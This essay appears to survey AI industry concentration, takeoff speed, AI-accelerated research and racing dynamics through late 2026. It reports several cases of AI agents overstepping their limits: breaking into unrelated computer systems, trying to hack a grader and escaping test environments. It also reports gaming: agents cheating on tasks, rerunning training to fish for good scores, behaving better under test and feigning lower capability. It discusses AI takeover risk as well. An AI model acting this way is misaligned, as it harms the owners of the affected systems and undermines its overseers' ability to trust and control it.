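The older scenarios did not distinguish between layers of the industry. Writers asked whether one project or many would hold power, and generally assumed that a capable project would have access to computers. By 2026, whether one or many held power depended on the layer.

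| Layer | Main actors | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | These five supply the vast majority of AI computing power |
| Chip ownership | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% at the end of 2025 |
| Use by leading developers | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | About 38% of operating chips |
| Models | The same developers and many others, including the Chinese open-weight companies | Rivals usually match a record within months |

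The top of the table is more concentrated than it looks, because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the American-designed chips. At the bottom, dozens of companies offer capable models, and open-weight models trail the best closed models by only about four months on Epoch AI's scale.

Those who control the chip supply can affect many model developers at once. The November rule, for example, may slow both Moonshot and Z.AI without the US government acting against their models directly. No model developer has comparable power over the chip industry. A model developer that falls behind can recover within a year, as Meta did, but a country that loses its chip supply may need many years to build its own factories.

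Google is unusual because it appears in every row. It designs chips, owns more computing power than any other company, develops leading models and rents hardware to Anthropic, a rival developer. If Google kept all its chips for itself, Anthropic would have to find a great deal of computing power elsewhere. So far Google has preferred to sell. Epoch AI (2026) notes that Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips, plans to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic, which would shift some ownership from Google to the developers.

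Having a few owners is still very different from having one, because the hyperscalers compete for customers. Anthropic rents from several of them, partly so that no single supplier can shut it down. The expectation that computing power would be the basic resource and that control of it would stay dispersed was therefore partly right. Computing power proved at least as important as Hanson thought, and much more important than Yudkowsky thought. A few companies control it, subject to one government's permission, but developers who are free to rent from any of those companies can still compete.

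### How long the spare capacity can last

Computing power may be less concentrated than the ownership figures suggest, since most of it probably still goes to users other than the five leading developers. According to Epoch AI, the rest likely goes to smaller language-model companies, businesses that run open-weight models, and AI for biology, robotics, images and recommendations. This gives smaller developers room to grow and makes it harder for one laboratory to buy all the computing power it wants.

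However, the same analysis argues that this room could disappear within a few years. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the total and keep growing at those rates. After t years their share would be:

share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

That comes to about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. If all five leading developers grew that fast from their combined 38%, they would be using 100% by about spring 2029. Epoch AI presents its version of this projection as a simple illustration, and there is too little evidence to say how fast Google DeepMind's and Meta's computing power is growing. Long contracts also tie up much of the remaining capacity, although Anthropic was able to rent Colossus 1, which a rival had been using.

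Once the leading developers use nearly all the world's AI chips, they can grow only as fast as the industry builds more. Companies were on course to spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that this spending would then have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth, even as chips improve. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029, which investors could hardly afford unless AI had greatly accelerated economic growth.

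Epoch AI therefore expects the leading developers' computing power to grow more slowly within a few years, or to make up most of the industry's total, or both. A slowdown would give smaller developers a better chance of renting what they need. If the leaders take most of the world's chips, many companies may know how to build a frontier model but be unable to get the hardware to train one.

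## Whether one developer could pull far ahead

A developer could leave its rivals behind without most of the world's chips if it improved its models faster than anyone could follow. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed judging whether this would put one project in charge by comparing the length of the takeoff with the lag between the leading project and the next one. If the takeoff lasts a week and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader will finish before the rival starts, and could gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the takeoff lasts 20 years, the same rival will go through nearly all of it alongside the leader, and several projects will probably complete it. If the takeoff and the lag are about equally long, either outcome is possible.

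The lag between developers is fairly easy to estimate, at least for released models. Rivals have matched half of the recent records within about three and a half months. The length of the takeoff still has to be forecast, and Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about it.

### Why Christiano expected gradual progress

Christiano expected a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, and over eight years before it first doubles in two. He expected this because slightly weaker versions of a powerful AI arrive earlier and are nearly as useful. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that he could point to many precedents. Chess programs, ships and computers all improved gradually, and British output rose along a smooth curve throughout the Industrial Revolution.

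He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. Before anyone builds an AI that is great at AI research, somebody will build one that is mediocre at it, and the mediocre one will already speed up research. Progress can still become extremely fast on this view, but rivals have some time to react.

Yudkowsky thought that some technologies have no useful weaker version. One of his examples was the nuclear bomb, since nobody had a slightly worse one before the first. The other was the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimps for science or technology, so a small change could make an enormous difference to those abilities. AI companies do select for usefulness, he argued, so they should already have made any simple change that would greatly improve their products. Yudkowsky accepted that this would change the shape of the curve of AI progress,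 but not that it would make the curve smooth.

He also doubted that past growth rates would last once AI did the research. Human engineers used to double the number of transistors on a chip about every 18 months, but minds that think a million times as fast would not need as long.

### What world output has done

World output shrank in 2020, rebounded in 2021 and has since grown by about 3% a year, so neither the four-year doubling nor the one-year doubling has happened. This hardly favours either side, since Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth too. He also argued that a gradual takeoff might not show up in the figures, because regulators can keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the cars work, and an AI with hostile aims might pretend to be less capable than it is.

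If very powerful AI is close, each year of ordinary growth makes the conditions of Christiano's prediction harder to meet. Suppose output first doubles in a single year in 2030. For his prediction to hold, output must already have doubled over a four-year period by the end of 2029. If it grows by 3% in both 2026 and 2027, it would have to grow by about 37% a year in 2028 and 2029. His prediction could fail even if AI capabilities improve quite smoothly, because companies need time to put new models to work.

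### How a speed-up changes a lead

Suppose a leading developer is four months ahead and then doubles its speed for a year. The table measures progress in months at the old pace. The followers either stay at the old pace, double their speed after a delay, or double it at once.

| What the followers do | Leader's progress | Followers' progress | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old pace | 24 months | 12 months | 16 months |
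| Double their speed four months after the leader | 24 months | 20 months | 8 months |
| Double their speed when the leader does | 24 months | 24 months | 4 months |

Sixteen months of progress at the old pace is about 19 points on Epoch AI's index. Customers would immediately notice a gap that large, which is nearly the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The middle row is perhaps the most realistic, because the followers reach the leader's old level after four months and then get the same benefit from it. At their new speed they need only four months to cover the remaining gap. Their lag on the calendar is therefore the same as before, but each month of it is worth twice as much. In general, if every developer goes through the same speed-up L months after the leader, and the leader has held a speed of s times the old pace for at least that long:

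gap in months of old progress = s × L

If progress were ten times faster, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at the old pace. In the terms of Bostrom's test, a takeoff at that speed would be short compared with the lag. It also matters whether the leader can keep the speed-up to itself. Followers can rent the leader's AI for their own research only if the leader has released it.

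### Steady gains from 2020 to 2025

The largest change of pace in this period came in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of its four measures around that time. A single straight line best fitted the results on the fourth, which uses WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI could not separate the causes of the speed-up, because developers started using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing power per answer within the same few months.

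OpenAI introduced this approach, but rivals matched it within months, and Google and OpenAI traded the lead during 2025.

People who expected a fast takeoff also found 2025 slower than they had predicted. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a company that automates its own programming and reaches superintelligence over the course of 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. By July, with more data, their figure was nearer 75%.

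Hanson and Christiano expected that no developer would pull far ahead, and through 2025 none did. This is fairly weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he thought the decisive step would come only once AI was good at AI research. In 2026 there were signs that AI was becoming good at it.

### Anthropic at twice its old speed

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

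The public evidence on whether one developer could pull far ahead is mostly a version of Epoch AI's index that Anthropic keeps for its own models, including some it has not released. Anthropic's score used to rise by about 15 points a year but has risen by about 29 a year since October 2025, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate of the ratio between the new and old rates as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies'. METR said a true ratio of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

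METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck to a further speed-up over the next year. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. If Anthropic was right to worry, it knows things about AI research that its rivals have not yet worked out.

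The critic dprkay argues in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that the same scores can also be fit by a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, together with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The distinction affects the size of a lead because a jump adds to it once, whereas a faster pace adds to it every month.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of speed-up. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version called a factor above two plausible,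 and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July.

Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The announcement therefore adds little to METR's estimate as evidence about the present.

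### What doubled progress requires

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, calculated how much AI must be helping researchers for overall progress to double. The progress of a model comes partly from more training compute, growing at some rate c, and partly from better methods, improving at some rate a. If AI speeds up only the methods, by a factor x, then doubling the total requires:

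c + x × a = 2 × (c + a), so x = 2 + c/a

When compute and methods contribute equally, x is 3. When compute contributes half as much as methods, x is 2.5. Researchers also need computers for experiments, and AI does not give them more computers. If labour and experiments matter equally, multiplying the results by x takes x² times as much labour. Allowing for some uncertainty in METR's estimate, Cotra put x between 2 and 3, which implies four to nine times as much labour.

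Cotra raised this figure to about ten, because researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's employees informally estimate that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold. Such self-reports can be far too high, but Cotra reached a similar number by a different method. She imagines each researcher getting ten days of working time for every day that passes outside, which is worth much more than nine extra colleagues. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring, no matter how many people it added. If she is right, a rival without equally good models cannot match the speed-up by hiring either.

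### Are the rivals speeding up too?

OpenAI also appears to have sped up, based on a different kind of evidence, pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training and before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. In November, Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the figures for models going back to GPT-3.5 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). They found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

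This does not necessarily mean that AI is doing the research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with plenty of unused computing power. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model released around the time of the break as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the fast decline will end once OpenAI has worked through this backlog.

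Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful, as Kaplan (2026) pointed out for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A sevenfold change in loss therefore does not mean a sevenfold change in ability. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has broken from its trend while two broader capability indexes have not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

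Google's position is less clear. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) covers a report in which Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen steadily. Its model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment. But Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains in an interview published on 29 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The October report probably deserves more weight than an interview remark because it measured the effect across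 the company.

Anthropic's year of doubled speed is close to the first row of the table above, so it offers a rough check. If Anthropic had moved twice as fast from October 2025 while everyone else kept the old pace, it would have gained a year's progress on them. Released models show nothing close to that gain. OpenAI was still setting records in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched the last of those records about six weeks later. Anthropic may have started from further behind, its rivals may have sped up too, or part of its lead may be in models that only the company can use.

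### What AI cannot yet do alone

An experiment by Epoch AI suggests that people still supply an important part of the research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the researchers' paper or had internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and had to think of an idea, program it, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

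After an adjustment for much slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and even that seems to have come from techniques it had learned in training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, did not fully match the human method either. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly copying it, and Fable 5.1 tried it but stopped using it after several bad results.

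This is consistent with METR's estimate, because a model that programs, runs experiments and analyses results can save researchers an enormous amount of time without producing any good ideas of its own. The result weakens the case that a project could pull far ahead with no people involved. But the test covers one research problem, and Anthropic and OpenAI already had stronger models by the time Epoch AI published the results.

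### Leads that outsiders cannot see

Published lags compare the dates on which companies released their models. Suppose the leader keeps a new model to itself for d months before releasing it, and the follower keeps its matching model for f months. Then:

true lag = published lag + d − f

If the published lag is four months, but the leader waits six months before releasing a model and the follower waits one, the true lag is nine months. If both wait equally long, the published lag is correct. A developer can therefore extend its real lead without any change in the rankings.

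Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-off jump followed by progress at the old pace. Including the internal models makes that reading harder to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The post also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guesses that AI companies use their own models with around 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary customers do. If so, two companies with equally good models could get very different amounts of research out of them.

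Developers who are behind cannot study a private model or train on its answers, but spies could suddenly shorten their lag by stealing the model's training recipe or weights.

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to disclose a little more. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the loss figures shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Kaplan responded by sharing Anthropic's loss curve. Because OpenAI measured loss on its own code, the two curves do not directly show which company is ahead.

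### Forecasts of a takeoff in 2027

The AI Futures Project took METR's estimate as a reason to expect a takeoff very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November 2026.

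All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task. They reached the first date in several ways:

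| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027, or later if the runs must also match a slower pace in May 2026 |

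The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because these methods rely heavily on data from one company over roughly one year. If METR's figure is too high, or the speed-up does not extend beyond tasks with clear answers, several of the dates would shift together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, and warns that a small error in the rate of acceleration can change the date a lot. But he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

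Christiano has also become much more alarmed. According to Mowshowitz, he said in November 2026 that very rapid progress was likely very soon and that AI could take over within six to twelve months. That timeline would be hard to reconcile with his 2018 prediction about world output, because output has barely begun to speed up. His argument about self-improvement has held up better. AI that was useful but unreliable at research arrived, and sped up at least one developer, before anyone fully automated research.

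On the AI Futures Project's dates, Bostrom's test no longer has a reassuring result. If a superhuman AI researcher appears in mid-2027 and AI surpasses experts at nearly everything by the end of that year, the critical part of the takeoff lasts about six months. Rivals have recently been three or four months behind, and perhaps more if the leader is holding models back, so the lag would be about as long as the takeoff. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and possibly the weights, which would bring a second power close behind even if other American companies fell back. The expectation that no leader would pull far ahead held up to the end of 2025, but its most important part, that nobody will gain a decisive advantage, cannot be tested yet.

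### A new method that needs little computing power

All these forecasts assume that developers will get there by improving language models. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks they never will, and that somebody will instead discover a different and far more efficient learning method. His evidence is the human brain, which is specified by a fairly small genome. Its design evolved for life on the savannah but also let people invent farming, science and computers. Byrnes sees most of the cortex as many copies of one general learning method, which nobody yet understands.

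Byrnes guesses that such a system could learn to think as well and as fast as a person on about one gaming graphics card, including all its training. He also guesses that getting from a version that seems barely relevant to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same stretch. On Byrnes's figures, 100 researchers could finish in under four months, and a single team might do it before anyone outside noticed, even without AI improving itself.

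Christiano would naturally reply that somebody would already have found anything so valuable. Byrnes grants that such late discoveries are rare, but offers wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as examples of simple ideas that people could have had much earlier. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that nobody had solved despite a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. That fits his point that a hard problem may have a solution nobody has yet thought of, but it counts against his claim that language models will be no more important to the search for a new method than earlier research tools such as programming libraries. If language models do find the method, the companies that run the most of them are likely to find it first.

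Byrnes answers that this would not change what happens afterwards. A short takeoff is only half of Bostrom's test, which also depends on how far ahead the leading project is. Byrnes expects the important work to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results, and he thinks tens of thousands of people and groups could train such a system once they know how. If the method were cheap and public, the discoverer would have a lead of perhaps weeks. One project could still pass Bostrom's test if the takeoff took only days, or if the discoverer kept the last step secret. The large AI companies would have a different advantage, because they already own or rent enough chips to run an enormous number of copies of the system.

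The main evidence against Byrnes is that language models keep acquiring abilities that sceptics thought would need a new method. He proposed testing whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue, with no human help. No language model has done that. If one does, he will lose most of his reason for expecting a different method to overtake language models.

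## Competition, safety and the role of governments

When several developers are nearly level, each knows it could lose its place by taking a few extra months for caution. The many-actor texts differed on how much harm this would do. Bostrom and two colleagues built a mathematical model in which rivals cut safety to get ahead. Christiano's 2019 post describes a slower loss of control, in which competing firms and states hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue measurable goals. Hanson was more hopeful, arguing in his 2009 post *Prefer Law To Values* that sharing a legal system with intelligent machines matters more than sharing their values. Machines that relied on property and contracts among themselves would have a reason not to rob humans, because doing so would weaken the rules that protected the machines too.

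### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The race works like this:

1. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest value of c − s builds its AI first.
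4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels make no difference.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking, so when µ is large, a team gains very little by skipping precautions.

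Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position and settle on the same safety level. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and beating a successful rival is worth s × e to it. The cost is the extra risk ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

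(ε/µ) × s × e = ε/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams and both µ and e equal to 1, s is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%.

This risk-taking gains the teams nothing as a group, since each still wins half the time, as it would if both took full precautions. But if one team returns to complete safety while the other stays at 0.5, the careful team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5%, while the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%. An agreement that both teams kept would remove the danger without changing either team's chance of winning, though each would be tempted to cheat a little.

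Disaster is more likely when the teams know one another's capabilities. The result then depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ, which isn't worth the risk as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e, where e is the rival's enmity. A leader who is 0.1 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 0.5 can therefore keep its lead only with a safety level of 0.2 or lower. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1.

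| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Private knowledge is usually safer than public knowledge, but public knowledge can be safer when both skill and enmity count for little. More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

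Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims. They also found that a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities. This is a concern in 2026, when AI developers can see from public test scores how close their rivals are. But developers also need information about one another to check that everyone is keeping an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

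The paper's model has one finish line, no customers and no government. Commenters on *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, proposed adding a regulator, and one argued that developers may need some kinds of safety just to make their systems work in the real world. Real developers release a new language model every few months and lose customers if it misbehaves, so they have more reason to be careful than the teams in the paper.

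### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety rules take competitors' behavior into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the decision and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall danger. Even so, one company's safety level now depends partly on another's, as it does in the model.

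Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third version, from February 2026, dropped that unilateral promise and separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. That may be true, but the same reasoning leads every team in the model to cut its precautions.

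Companies have also published safety documents late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, which describes the model and its safety tests, about three weeks later.

More serious failures followed in 2026. In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings some months before the company's agents started breaking into other organisations' computers. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without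 permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own.

Competition is only one possible explanation for these incidents. Containing capable agents may be hard, and a company with no rivals could have made the same mistakes. The ignored warnings are better evidence of competitive pressure, because they suggest that people at OpenAI saw a danger and the company went ahead anyway.

### Developers that accepted a cost

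Moonshot gave up some performance for safety, which shows that competition does not always push safety down to the lowest level. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) describes how the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training data, lowering its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The sacrifice was limited, since the model still scored far above its predecessor's 33%. Anyone who downloads the weights can also try to train the missing skills back in.

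The security company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios and found very large differences between models (*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, December 2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

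A uniform race to the bottom should not produce a spread like this, especially with some of the most capable models near the top. But customers notice cheating. A coding agent that fakes test results is useless to the programmer who bought it, so developers would have a reason to reduce cheating even if they cared only about sales. They have less commercial reason to reduce other dangers, such as help with weapons, which mostly harm people who are not customers. The two Google models also differ from each other, so the spread is not only between companies. And a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use.

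Despite the ignored warnings, OpenAI has also stopped work for safety reasons. Fortune reported in late September 2026 that the company was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment. In the race model, a team that stops while its rivals continue gives up its chance of winning.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can raise safety standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "race to the top" that works partly through recruitment. When new employees chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

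Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that a company trying to stay in the lead speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the "top" Anthropic is racing towards is far too low. He also suspects that some job candidates name a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits.

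The expectation that competition erodes caution has partly held. Companies have weakened promises for reasons that match the model almost exactly, but their behaviour varies far too much to be a simple race to the bottom.

### The slowdown that companies discussed

In January 2026, Amodei still thought that slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, explains that he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably and because the Hugging Face incident suggested what a more capable swarm could do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet.

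He also explained how researchers could use the extra time from a pause, a question that had troubled earlier proposals. He argued that studying the models of 2023 to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But the models of 2026 can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn a great deal from them, and an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk.

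Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what other developers did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Only the first step was a commitment, and Puel calls the unilateral measures modest. In terms of the race model, though, any later agreement would need evaluators who can see a company's real safety level.

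Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals the same day. Less than a week later, on 18 September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement that makes subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

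Amodei had anticipated the problem, and his essay asked the US government for a narrow waiver to permit certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs object to rivals settling the matter among themselves, not to companies asking for regulation or even an exemption.

The government was unsympathetic. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to limit development together (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

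These suspicions have some historical basis. One of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Another cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court refused to weigh that danger against the benefits of competition. Defenders of a pact to slow AI would have to make a similar argument, though about a much larger danger.

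Most of the experts opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities, such as a letter from the Justice Department on whether it would challenge a particular plan. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. This room probably covers sharing test methods or reporting incidents. An agreement on how fast to improve products would do the most to change the race, but it is much harder to defend.

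Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports a view that contradicts the race model's usual result. Drexler's argument for diverse systems that check one another suggests one reason the view might be right, since merging the leading teams would leave fewer independent checks. The race model omits this effect because its teams never check one another's work.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have independent board members oversee all of this work. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which lets them coordinate on safety practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements.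 It doesn't limit the speed of AI development or penalize companies that break their promises.

### What the older texts expected of states

States appear in the older scenarios mostly as competitors. Hanson thought in 1994 that a ban on uploads would last only until some country went ahead, and Christiano expected states that slowed down to fall behind. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also considered whether governments would notice a promising project in time to take control of it, and whether countries might build advanced AI together. The race model includes no governments. These texts contain much less about routine governance, such as regulators inspecting private companies, courts hearing customers' complaints and officials asking researchers not to publish something.

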